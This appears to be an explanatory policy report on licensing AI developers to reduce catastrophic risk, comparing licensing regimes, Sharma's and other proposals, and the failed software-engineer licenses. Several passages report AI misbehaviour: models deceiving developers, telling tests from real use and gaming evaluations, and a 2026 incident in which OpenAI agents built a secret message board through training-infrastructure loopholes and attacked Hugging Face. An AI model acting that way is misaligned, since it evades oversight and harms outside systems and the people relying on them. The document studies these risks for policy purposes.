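# Licensing the People Who Build AI: Could It Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

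## What does it mean to license the people who build AI models?

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to do a defined kind of work unless they personally hold permission from a public authority. Doctors and airline pilots are familiar examples. Every US state and territory has a Medical Practice Act that sets the requirements for practicing medicine and empowers a medical board to enforce them, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents those boards. The Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's licensing of physicians in 1889, and licensing has since spread well beyond medicine. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, estimate that licensing laws covered about 5% of the American workforce in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

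The people who build large AI models do not currently need a license. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) has argued that they should, as part of the professionalization of AI engineering. Professionalization is the wider process by which an occupation gains common training, standards, a code of ethics, licenses and a way to discipline its own members. Whether a license would make an AI catastrophe less likely depends on what it covers, who must hold it, and how it is meant to change what AI companies do.

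### What counts as an occupational license

Carollo and colleagues define an occupational license as a credential from a government agency that gives a person legal authority to do a specific job. The license belongs to an individual, who usually has to demonstrate competence to get it, and doing the work without it is illegal. The other instruments that governments use, or might use for AI, lack one of these features or cover something other than the work of building models.

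| Instrument | Who or what holds it | What the holder must show | What is illegal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A person | Only name, address and type of work | Doing the work |
| Certification | A person | Competence | Nothing, or only the use of the word "certified" |
| Protected job title | A person | Usually competence | Using the title |
| Occupational license | A person | Competence | Doing the work |
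| Company license | A firm | That the firm meets set conditions | Developing or releasing AI models |
| Model approval | A single AI model | That the model passes set tests | Training or releasing that model |
| User license | A person who uses AI | Usually some training | Using certain AI systems |

An engineer who loses a license has to stop doing the licensed work, while one who loses only a certification can keep doing the same work for the same employer. A credential's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a National Governors Association guide for state officials, gives the example of "certified nurse aides" in American nursing homes. In federally regulated homes, nobody may provide certain services without that credential, so it is in effect a license.

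Louisiana's statutes, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 Louisiana Laws* (2021), rank occupational licensing as the most restrictive option for regulating an occupation. The ranking starts with market competition, customer ratings and private lawsuits, followed by rules on how a business provides a service, inspection, bonding or insurance, and registration. States seem to adopt more restrictive options more readily than they return to less restrictive ones. Carollo and colleagues, whose records run from 1870 to 2020, found that states eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration policies with licensing, and seldom repealed a licensing law. A license for AI developers would probably be hard to withdraw once enacted, which makes it unsuitable as an experiment.

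### The parts of a licensing regime

The clearest template is NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a draft statute for licensing engineers and surveyors. NCEES, whose members are the engineering and surveying boards of all US states and territories, offers the draft to legislatures as a model. It contains nearly every part that a license for AI developers would need.

The statute opens by prohibiting anyone from practicing engineering, offering to practice it, or using a title that suggests a license, unless they have a license or are exempt. The license is personal, and its holder cannot transfer it.

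A licensing system also defines a scope of practice, the list of tasks that only license holders may perform or supervise. NCEES draws this scope broadly for engineering, to include any service or creative work that requires engineering education, training and experience and that could affect public health, safety or welfare. It makes a large exception for employees and subordinates, who may work without a license as long as they make no final designs or decisions and a licensed engineer is in "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision. An unlicensed junior could therefore do most of the calculations for a bridge, but a licensed engineer would have to make the final decisions.

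The entry requirements for engineers are a suitable degree, two national examinations, five references and four years of progressively more demanding experience. A master's degree reduces the experience to three years, and a doctorate can reduce it to two. When a license is first created, nobody has passed its examination yet. Legislatures often deal with this by grandfathering, which means licensing people already in the occupation without making them meet the new entry requirements. Under the version NCEES provides for photogrammetrists, who make maps from photographs, a board may license those with at least eight years in the profession if they apply by a fixed date. An AI license would need a similar clause or a long delay before it took effect. To have four years of experience in December 2026, an applicant would need to have started around the time ChatGPT launched.

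A license also requires its holder to meet standards. The board writes the detailed rules of conduct, and the statute also lists grounds for punishment, including negligence, work outside the engineer's areas of competence, and sealing documents that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised. The seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and license number, makes possible what people in other fields call sign-off, a rule that work may not proceed until a named license holder approves it and takes responsibility for it.

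A licensing board runs this system, admitting people to the occupation, setting its rules and disciplining its members. Under the NCEES draft, the governor appoints a mix of engineers, surveyors and members of the public who have never held a license. The professional members should preferably come from lists supplied by professional societies. The board is funded by fees and similar income and gets nothing from the state's general fund. This protects it from politicians who might cut its budget, but it also keeps the board close to the occupation it oversees. That closeness raises the worry of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes under the control of the people or firms it is meant to regulate.

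Discipline starts with a written complaint, which anyone may file. If the board finds grounds for charges and does not settle the case informally, it holds a hearing at which the accused may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. By majority vote, the board can reprimand, fine or suspend the accused or revoke their license, and the accused can appeal to a court. Engineers remain personally responsible for engineering they do on behalf of a firm.

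The last part of the licensing system is the offense of unlicensed practice. The board can fine offenders and may treat each day of continued violation as a separate offense. The draft makes a first violation a misdemeanor and any later one a felony. Without this offense, the system would amount to a certification scheme. NCEES also asks firms that practice engineering to hold their own certificate, but it exempts a firm that does engineering only for itself or for its parent or subsidiary.

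### Who builds a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. First, developers and data workers collect and clean an immense amount of data, much of it from the internet. In the second stage, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward outputs they want and penalize those they do not, and alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Fourth, engineers combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests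 or tools that let it act on a computer. The company then deploys the system, either to customers or among its own staff. In the final stage, it monitors and updates the system. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

"AI developer" could mean almost anyone involved in building a model. Research scientists devise the training methods and choose which experiments to run. Engineers write the training software and keep it running across thousands of machines. Data workers, many of them contractors, label examples and grade outputs. Safety testers probe the model for dangerous abilities before release, while safety researchers look for ways to make it behave as intended. Security staff guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief could copy them. Executives approve the budget, the large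 training runs and the release, and a board of directors oversees the executives.

Licensing everyone on the list would include contractors who make no important decisions, while licensing only engineers would leave out the executive who approves a release over a tester's objection. Some observers hold that building AI begins with boards and executives. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replies that these people lack the technical expertise to judge what they ask for. Sharma compares them to hospital administrators, who set budgets but cannot cut them in ways that would force physicians into malpractice. Sharma would let the licensing body define "building AI" so that the definition can change with the technology.

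The National Governors Association reproduces Nebraska's list of conditions for when to license an occupation. The work should threaten enough harm to justify restricting entry, and practitioners should be highly independent and hard to supervise closely. The law should be able to define the scope of practice clearly, and the tasks should not be ones that the general public commonly performs. Frontier AI development meets the condition about harm if the risks described below are real. It fits the conditions about independence and scope less well, because its practitioners work in teams under managers and much of their work resembles the programming, statistics and data work that people do everywhere. An engineer can seal the final drawing of a bridge, but a model that many people adjust over several months has no obvious equivalent unless the law creates one at a fixed point, such as the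 start of training or the decision to release.

### Where catastrophic risk comes from

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or comparable lasting harm. One possible cause is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm on a large scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for regulating the companies that build such models, gives the example of a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop those novices.

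The other way is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could happen without a malicious user. A model might pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and deceive them to keep pursuing it. The report's experts judged that the systems of their time lacked the capabilities for this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, which is old for this field. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could test a dangerous model and see nothing wrong.

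Much of the danger from either source can arise inside a company before it sells anything. A model acquires its abilities in training, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Companies also use models internally, where outsiders see very little. A model could escape its developers' control at this stage. A thief could also copy the weights before launch, and would get the model without the filters and monitoring that surround a public product. Customer complaints, lawsuits and rules about what a company may sell come too late in such cases.

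This is probably the best reason to look at individual developers, since they are present when it happens. Sharma similarly argues that safety has to be part of the engineering process from the beginning, because inspectors cannot easily find or undo faults in a finished system. The scope of practice would have to match that reasoning, however. Sharma proposes a license to build commercial AI products, and a statute that followed this wording closely might not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

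### How a license might lower the risk

A theory of impact is a chain of causes that should lead from a policy to the result its supporters want. For licensing AI developers, the chain runs as follows:

1. The license changes the position of individuals: who may do the work, what they know, what they stand to lose, and whom they answer to apart from their employer.
2. People in this new position behave differently at work.
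3. Their behavior changes what the company decides about training, testing, security, internal use and release.
4. Those decisions make large-scale misuse or loss of control less likely.

Suppose a safety tester finds, a week before launch, that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The tester has learned a professional standard that covers such findings and could lose their license for approving the model, so they withhold approval. The company postpones the launch and builds better safeguards, and fewer people can get that help. Any of these steps could go differently. The standard might not cover the case, or the tester might approve the model anyway. An executive might find another license holder who is willing to approve it. The safeguards might not work, or a competitor might release an equally capable model the following month. Because the benefit depends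 on every step, a license that doubled the number of objections inside a company would do nothing for safety if management overruled them all.

Sharma developed the argument mainly with more ordinary harms in mind, such as biased systems, bad medical advice and faulty diagnostic tools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months, and reviewers later found basic errors in how the tools were trained or tested. Better-qualified engineers would plausibly have made fewer of those errors, and each error avoided would have helped. Catastrophic risk may not fall as steadily, because it can depend heavily on one decision at one company.

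Supporters can argue that licensing would reduce catastrophic risk through five routes. The first is safer practice, in which training and binding standards lead developers to make fewer dangerous mistakes. The second is refusal, in which developers decline to do unsafe work or sign off on it because they could lose their license for going along. The third is whistleblowing, in which developers raise warnings outside the company because they have a duty to the public and a board that receives complaints. The fourth is talent flows, which change if the license affects who enters the field, which employers they choose and which country they work in. The fifth is pace. If the requirements shrink the supply of qualified people or add approval steps, AI development slows and safety work has more time to catch up.

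## Who has proposed licensing AI developers, and what would they require?

The most detailed proposal is *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 law review article by Sharma of Fordham University. It touches on all five routes to lower risk. Academics, lawyers and engineering societies have made shorter proposals. They disagree about who should need a license, and hardly any of them aim to prevent a catastrophe.

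### Why Sharma looks to engineers

Sharma traces harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Some of their mistakes are technical and make a system less accurate, like using Seattle house prices to train a tool that values homes in Oaxaca, Mexico. Others are ethical, such as producing a bigoted chatbot by training it on posts from 8chan, a forum notorious for extremism.

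Many decisions have no correct technical answer. COMPAS, a program used in bail and sentencing decisions, scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. High scores predicted reoffending equally well whatever the defendant's race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that no system could treat the races alike in both respects, so somebody has to choose which kind of equal treatment to give up. Engineers now make such choices, and Sharma thinks their education prepares them poorly for this.

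Sharma doubts that anyone else can correct these decisions in time. Customers cannot inspect a model, and plaintiffs struggle to prove that it caused their injury. Regulators cannot match the salaries at AI companies, and their rules quickly become outdated. Some laws, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but companies will likely find ways to get the same capabilities with less. The companies have the expertise, but after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, competition pushed them to release products they had been holding back as too risky.

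This diagnosis fits careless mistakes better than deliberate decisions. Training would help an engineer who does not know how to test a model. But an engineer who knows a model is unsafe and has orders to continue needs some power over the employer. That engineer may gain nothing by refusing alone, a problem that Inga Strümke and colleagues have modeled as a social dilemma. Sharma expects a license to provide that power, because an employer could not order a licensed engineer to commit malpractice.

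### What Sharma would require

Very few AI degrees include compulsory courses in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would add them, along with material from other disciplines. Graduates would then have to show their competence to a licensing board. States run most such boards, but Sharma prefers a federal one because AI products cross state lines easily. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

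In the 2023 version of the proposal, Sharma described a licensing body made up of AI engineers. In the 2025 version, Sharma adds members of the public and suggests equal numbers of practicing and non-practicing engineers, to answer the objection that professional boards protect their own members. Sharma would also consider giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

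Sharma would require a license to train a model, but would let the board decide whether compiling the data or testing the model also requires one. If testing did not, a safety tester who approved a dangerous model would have no license to revoke.

The board and professional associations would then write detailed, binding standards. Sharma's model is the handbook that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public comment. Sharma considers the existing AI guidelines thin, including the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, which has opposed licensing software engineers. Six years is a long time in AI, but Sharma argues that a profession can start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later.

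Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. After an investigation, the board could impose anything from extra training to the loss of the license. Sharma takes a lesson about responsibility from the 1981 collapse of the Hyatt Regency walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and argued that each engineer on the project was responsible only for their own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives final approval to a product responsible for everything from the choice of training data to the last safety tests.

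Engineers would also face malpractice suits. In these suits, other engineers testify about what a competent practitioner would have done, and the court defers to them. An engineer who followed a respected minority view would not be liable. Courts have declined to hold software developers to this professional standard, partly because no licensing law governs them. Under Sharma's plan, injured people could sue an engineer even if they had no contract with them, and the engineer could not use a contract to prevent this. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for physicians, which would give managers a financial reason not to demand risky work.

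Professional custom is a poor safeguard when a whole field lacks good methods. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable model under control, an engineer who trained one in the usual way could show that any competent colleague would have done the same. Lawsuits also come after the injury, which is too late in a catastrophe. The disciplinary board looks more useful because it could punish a breach of the standards before anyone is harmed.

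### The exemption for research

Sharma's license would cover only commercial AI products, so people in research labs and in open-source communities, which publish code or models for anyone to use, could work without one. She compares them to physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory and so are not practicing medicine, though she allows that their work may warrant other regulation. The exemption helps her answer critics who say that licensing would discourage innovation. In an interview with Jim McDermott for Fordham, she said she sees innovation as closer to discovery than to commercialization. She would accept fewer products on the market as long as research stayed robust.

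This exemption is probably the proposal's most important feature for catastrophic risk, because much of the danger can arise before a company sells anything. The comparison with medicine is weak here because an untested drug does nothing until someone takes it, while an AI agent with internet access can affect outsiders during an experiment.

The boundary between research and products would also be hard to draw at a frontier developer. Sharma herself writes that research labs "merged with product factories overnight" once the race to release AI began. A court might treat every training run at such a company as product work, which would leave the exemption with little effect there. Or the company might call a run research and work without license holders until it decided what to sell.

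Some of Sharma's own examples also make the open-source exemption awkward. Google built a facial recognition system but withheld it as too dangerous. Clearview AI then released a similar product. By Sharma's account, its founder had no real talent for AI engineering and relied on open-source code and published research. Sharma also warns that someone could adapt an open model to create novel biological weapons. Her plan would still give the profession some influence over what companies publish. If the profession's standards prohibited the open release of highly capable models, a company such as Meta could not make its licensed engineers release one.

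The 2025 article mentions rogue AI agents only briefly, as a long-term threat. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reportedly breached an Australian government health portal. In an October interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Sharma said she had not expected this so soon. She again called for a licensed profession, in which engineers could object to an order on safety grounds without having to resign.

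Sharma's license probably would not have covered the work behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026), about 1,200 agents began to communicate on their own and exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure to build a secret message board. Roughly 700 of them then joined forces against Hugging Face. On this account, the trouble started inside OpenAI, not in a product on sale. Some of the engineers in charge would presumably have held licenses for their other work, and a board could write rules of conduct that also applied to their research. But OpenAI could lawfully have given the job to people without a license.

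Without the exemption, training or running a model would require a license, whether or not anyone planned to sell it. The rules could then cover dangerous experiments, internal use, and tests that give agents access to outside networks. An engineer could lose a license over a model that never went on the market.

Taken literally, the wider requirement would also cover students, professors and hobbyists. A legislature could exempt them by requiring licenses only above a certain amount of training computation, though Sharma criticizes such thresholds, or only for people who work for frontier developers. The second option looks more practical, since there are few such companies and their researchers handle the most capable models first, but it would miss people elsewhere who modify a published model. Sharma would also need a new answer to the critics, because the license would now restrict discovery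 as well as sales.

Sharma wants more than a better-drafted statute, and told Gosier that the change she has in mind is "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". She thinks engineers need ways to meet freely, share information and build up their knowledge and skills, because that is how professions develop. If she is right, a license that Congress enacted in a hurry after an AI disaster would bring the penalties of a profession without the loyalty to colleagues and the public that is supposed to make those penalties work. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more doubtful, writing in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he saw the appeal of licensing but was not sure it was feasible.

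### Who would need a license under other proposals

Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, would cover far more people than Sharma would. In the Law Gazette in late 2023, they called for a "code for coders" that would apply to anyone who develops AI systems in the course of business, meaning anyone paid to do it. British financial regulation similarly covers people based on what they do, regardless of job title or degree. Turner and Goodman's definition would include salaried researchers at frontier developers, even nonprofit ones, so it avoids the gap in Sharma's plan. It might also include contractors who label data, unless regulators read "develops" narrowly. Turner and Goodman want these rules for individuals in addition to rules for companies and for the technology. They say little about what the code would contain.

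Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, suggested that licensing could begin with a smaller group, the developers of high-risk or public-sector systems such as facial recognition for the police. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and he doubted that these would achieve much without penalties. A computing society could expel a developer who broke its code of ethics, but the developer could carry on working. He also thought it odd to license people who provide a public service but not those who build systems to replace their judgment.

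Mittelstadt warned against treating organizational failures as individual ones, since employers will always constrain what developers can do. He also noted that no single person fully understands how some AI systems work, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one team member. This counts against any plan, including Sharma's, in which one person answers for a whole model, because that person would be vouching for a great deal that they could not check.

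The US National Society of Professional Engineers says in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. It names energy, water, health care, transportation and infrastructure as critical areas. A general-purpose model might fall outside this rule because its developer does not build it for any of those uses, even if someone could later use it to attack a power grid.

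In separate comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that publishes technical standards, NSPE asked that a credentialed person have authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods. That authority would be significant if it covered large training runs. But NSPE would accept a "duly certified" individual in place of a licensed engineer, so the credential might not be a license. NSPE also has an interest in the outcome, since such a rule would create work for licensed engineers.

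In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, the Irish computer scientists Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) suggested a similar role, the "AI Architect", a member of a regulated profession who would certify AI systems much as chartered civil engineers certify structures. Under the more detailed proposal in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (Ní Fhaoláin, Hines and Nallur, 2023), most developers would need no license, but the law would require an architect's approval for certain AI systems. The architect would check the data, follow the system through development and deployment, and explain its decisions to the people it affects.

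The architect's legal duties would override the employer's orders, and dismissing an architect for fulfilling those duties could count as wrongful dismissal. Architects would also need insurance against negligence claims. Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions require such insurance, all in work that can damage people's health, safety or rights. They argue that AI belongs in the same group.

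This plan is narrower than Sharma's but in one way better suited to catastrophic risk, because it gives an identifiable person the power to stop a system at fixed points in its development. However, Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues would first require architects for AI systems that governments buy, and extend the rule to other areas later. A frontier developer could train and use its own model for years before the rule applied to it. They propose to test the idea as it spreads by comparing projects that caused harm with projects in which an architect had set duties. This could show whether architects prevent common harms, such as violations of rights, but catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison to show whether architects prevent them.

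The most recent call comes from the British Computer Society, Britain's chartered institute for IT. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh on September 24, 2026 that AI needed a professional structure like those for doctors, lawyers and engineers, citing the Hugging Face break-in among other recent incidents. As O'Sullivan reports the speech, she asked for standards, ethical training and independent scrutiny, but not a compulsory license. Much of the speech concerned assurance, the work of checking AI systems so that buyers and the public can trust them. In a survey, four in five of the society's members said they wanted recognized ethical training or certification in AI, which is some evidence of demand for a voluntary credential.

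| Proposal | Who it covers | What it requires | Main harms in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Engineers who build commercial AI products | A license, binding standards, discipline and malpractice liability | Biased, inaccurate or manipulative products |
| Turner and Goodman, in the Law Gazette | Anyone paid to develop AI | Professional regulation and a code of conduct | Bias, fake news and AI-created pandemics |
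| Mittelstadt | At first, developers of high-risk or public-sector systems | A license | Harm to privacy, autonomy and other individual interests |
| NSPE | People whose AI systems directly affect public safety | The same licensing standards as for engineers | Failures in areas such as health care, transportation and infrastructure |
| Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues | "AI Architects" who approve certain systems | A license, insurance and sign-off | Harm to health, safety and rights |
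| British Computer Society, as reported by O'Sullivan | People who develop or check AI systems | Standards and ethical training, with no compulsory license | Untrustworthy systems and rogue agents |

### The missing case for catastrophic risk

Hardly anyone has argued in print for licensing individual developers to prevent a catastrophe. Sharma discusses rogue agents in only a few sentences, and Turner and Goodman list existential risk among other dangers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has come closest. He told the US Senate that governments could make catastrophic outcomes less likely by influencing four factors (Bengio, 2023). The first was access, including who can tinker with powerful AIs and what protocols they must follow. Governments could control access by licensing individual developers, but they could also do it by licensing companies.

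Bengio was more specific about individuals in remarks to the BBC the same year. According to *AI Godfather Yoshua Bengio Expresses His AI Doubts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he feared that terrorists and others could use AI to develop chemical weapons, and he proposed that computer scientists be required to complete ethical training and certification. This would amount to a license if the law barred uncertified people from the work. Information Age's *AI development needs state control, says pioneer* also reports the call for ethical training, but it describes government registration and audits as requirements for companies.

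Other people who worry about catastrophe have mostly proposed licensing companies or their models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of frontier AI, cites support for licensing from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The senators would make a company's license depend on its risk management, testing and incident reporting. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three levels of license to guard against risks as severe as human extinction, including one for any training run above 10^25 computing operations. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a personal license to prevent misuse, but for users of advanced AI rather than its developers.

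Some of these writers would also restrict the research that Sharma exempts. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would enforce bans on large-scale training and limit research. Such a treaty would leave license holders little frontier work.

A license aimed at preventing catastrophe could still use parts of the existing proposals. Turner and Goodman's definition would include paid researchers. The approvals that Ní Fhaoláin and colleagues describe could be required before a large training run and before internal use, and Sharma's board could discipline anyone who gave approval in breach of the standards. Someone would have to write those standards, including which test results should stop a training run. Sharma's examples offer little guidance on that question because they mostly concern biased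 data and inaccurate predictions.

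## What happened when software engineers were offered licenses?

According to Speed's *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, in June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made Texas the first American state to license software engineers. A national licensing exam opened in 2013 but closed in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. Most of the software engineers concerned could legally work without a license, though some opponents of licensing AI developers treat the episode as proof that the idea fails.

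### From Texas to a national exam

The push to license software engineers began with a dispute over the title "engineer". Almost every state restricts who may use it, and in the 1990s software companies began certifying people under titles such as "network engineer". According to *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers* (Bagert, 1999), this worried the engineering boards, and by 1997 the Texas board was seriously considering a license for software engineers.

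At first the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) agreed to help write the exam. Since 1993 it had worked with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, on making software engineering a profession. Their joint projects included a code of ethics and a "body of knowledge", an agreed account of what a software engineer should know. But in May 1999 the ACM's Council came out against licensing, calling it premature and ineffective against unreliable software. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee that oversaw the body of knowledge. White and Simons (2002) explain in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* that the Council thought the committee had become too closely tied to promoting licenses.

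The Texas board told an ACM panel it wanted licenses "to assure the public safety". The panel replied that nobody knew how to write a test that would ensure this. An engineer can check a building against a building code, but software had no equivalent. *Not Now, Not Like This* (2000), which defends the ACM Council's decision not to support licensing, adds that ACM support would have given people false confidence that the problem was solved. Some Council members also suspected that engineering bodies wanted fees from a growing occupation. But a minority of the panel thought licensing was inevitable and wanted the ACM to help shape it.

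The IEEE's societies kept working with the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), and together they developed a national exam. Twelve people took it in April 2013, and six passed. NCEES, which ran the exam once a year, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings. This count, often given as the final total, excludes the last two sittings, and 19 people had registered for the first of those. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board voted to end this one after April 2019. Other small exams drew more first-time candidates. In April 2017, the software exam had 15, compared with 55 for naval architecture and 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

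### Knight and Leveson's case against licensing

After its first decision, the ACM asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson to lead a task force on software whose failure could kill people. The members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software and a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices. They unanimously rejected licensing under the existing system for engineers. Knight and Leveson (2002) explain why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, considering first whether such a license could work in practice and then whether it would protect anyone.

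Applicants had to pass two exams. The first was the eight-hour Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which tested chemistry, fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and the strength of materials in the morning. Computer science students rarely took courses in these subjects, and learning them would have left less time for software. In the afternoon, candidates could choose a branch of engineering, but software was not an option. A branch needed at least 100 accredited university departments to qualify, and Knight and Leveson knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the United States.

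The second exam was supposed to test professional practice. The examiners had switched entirely to multiple choice after candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions brought legal challenges. Every question therefore needed one demonstrably right answer, and Knight and Leveson doubted that this format could test skill in designing safety-critical software. The examiners also took about three years to update an exam, and most states issued licenses for life, so someone who graduated in 1970 and had learned nothing since could still hold one.

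It was also unclear who should apply. A large program involves people who write requirements, design the system, write code, test it and manage the project. Licensing all of them seemed impractical, and Knight and Leveson saw little benefit in it. Many would also have needed a license in every state where their employer had an office or sold the software.

Even if states solved all this, Knight and Leveson expected little or no gain in safety. Nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or a government and was exempt from licensing. The body of knowledge an IEEE committee was compiling explicitly left out the special techniques such software requires. Examiners would set the pass mark at minimal competence, because nobody would accept a test that kept many people out of an occupation short of workers. Most states also issued a single license for all kinds of engineering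 and let holders judge what they were competent to do. A licensed bridge designer could approve pacemaker software and would face discipline only if the board found out.

Knight and Leveson also worried about malpractice suits. Sharma welcomes these suits because courts would defer to the testimony of other engineers, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that lawyers, insurers, judges and jurors weigh this evidence. Insurers would then reward whatever practices held up in court, even if an engineer believed another method was safer.

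A legislature could fix several of these problems by abolishing the exemption, writing a separate exam or issuing one national license, but it could not supply the missing knowledge. AI has a similar gap, since there are no agreed standards for making a highly capable model safe.

### What supporters said in reply

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought opponents expected too much of licensing. A college degree guarantees nothing either, and people still value it. Medical licensing does not prevent all incompetent surgery, but Frailey believed it improves a patient's odds. The ACM wanted to establish the field's body of knowledge before anyone issued licenses, whereas Frailey argued that licensing forces a field to define and organize what it knows.

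The field did become more organized. *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Laplante, 2014) reports that the United States had 21 accredited software engineering degrees by 2014. Licensing may have contributed, but universities were already creating such degrees, and the accreditation board had asked for guidelines before Texas issued its first license.

Laplante chaired the committee that wrote the national exam, although he had argued against licensing as recently as 2005. He changed his mind partly after reading about the early struggles over medical licensing. He thought critics exaggerated the difficulty of the Fundamentals exam. The unfamiliar topics made up a small part of it, and candidates could learn them in a review course. Some software engineers might even need those topics, since someone who writes control software for a power station has good reason to understand thermodynamics.

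He also reassured readers that very few of them would need a license. He wrote that licensing was mandatory for "certain software engineers" in 40 states. The requirement applied only to people who offered their services directly to the public and worked on systems whose failure could endanger the public. The states had not settled which systems those were, or which documents a licensed engineer should seal.

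That reassurance may have calmed opponents, but it supports much of Knight and Leveson's argument about safety, because a license can't make dangerous software much safer if it leaves out nearly everyone who writes that software.

### Why so few people applied

The industrial exemption, as engineers call it, lets people work on their own employer's products without a license. The details differ by state, and NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 US states and territories with licensing exemptions of some kind. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts companies and their full-time staff when they research, develop or design products that the company makes, specifically including computer software.

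Until 2003, the Texas exemption did not cover employees with final authority to approve designs for products that would go to the public. On paper, the person who gave final approval to a company's software might have needed a license even if nobody else on the team did. However, according to *Not Now, Not Like This*, the Texas license applied only to consultants, so the condition may have had little effect in practice. The legislature removed the condition in *S.B. No. 277*, which also added software to the exempt products. But the act let the engineering board require a licensed engineer's seal on certain products if necessary for public safety. The board could probably have used that power to create compulsory work for licensed software engineers.

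State agencies must approve civil engineers' designs for roads and many other structures, and a licensed engineer has to authorize the documents. In 2001, by Knight and Leveson's account, about 40% of civil engineers had a license, compared with 10% of electrical engineers, who more often design products inside companies. Software engineers had even less reason to apply, because no agency required a licensed engineer to authorize a program.

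Parnas (2021), a computer scientist who has long supported licensing, writes in *Software Engineering* that software licensing lacks "demand-side legislation", meaning laws that let only license holders provide certain products or services. He considers progress on software licenses "almost inconsequential" without such laws.

The Fundamentals exam discouraged people too, since they had to pass it before they could take the software exam. Tim Miller, who directed exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that people who were not taking the first exam would probably not take the second. In 2006, Texas had also ended a route to the license based on experience alone. But the Fundamentals exam is unlikely to be the main reason for the low numbers. Electrical engineers study much more of its material in their degrees, and nine in ten of them still had no license. Miller added that it was hard to get people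 to take an exam if the boards were not regulating the profession.

### Canada's fight over a job title

Canadian law is stricter, at least on paper. In July 2022, all the provincial and territorial engineering regulators signed a letter stating that nobody in Canada could use the title "software engineer" without an engineering license, according to Engineers Canada, their umbrella body.

Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, asked a court to stop two companies from using the title "software engineer". They were Jobber, an Edmonton software firm, and Getty Images, which operated in the province as iStock. The companies employed many "software engineers", but only three people at the two firms had APEGA permits. *Engineering regulators stand firm* (Snyder, 2024) reports that Jobber's chief executive threatened in October 2022 to move the company's headquarters out of Alberta. Technology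 executives told the premier that the rule made it harder to recruit.

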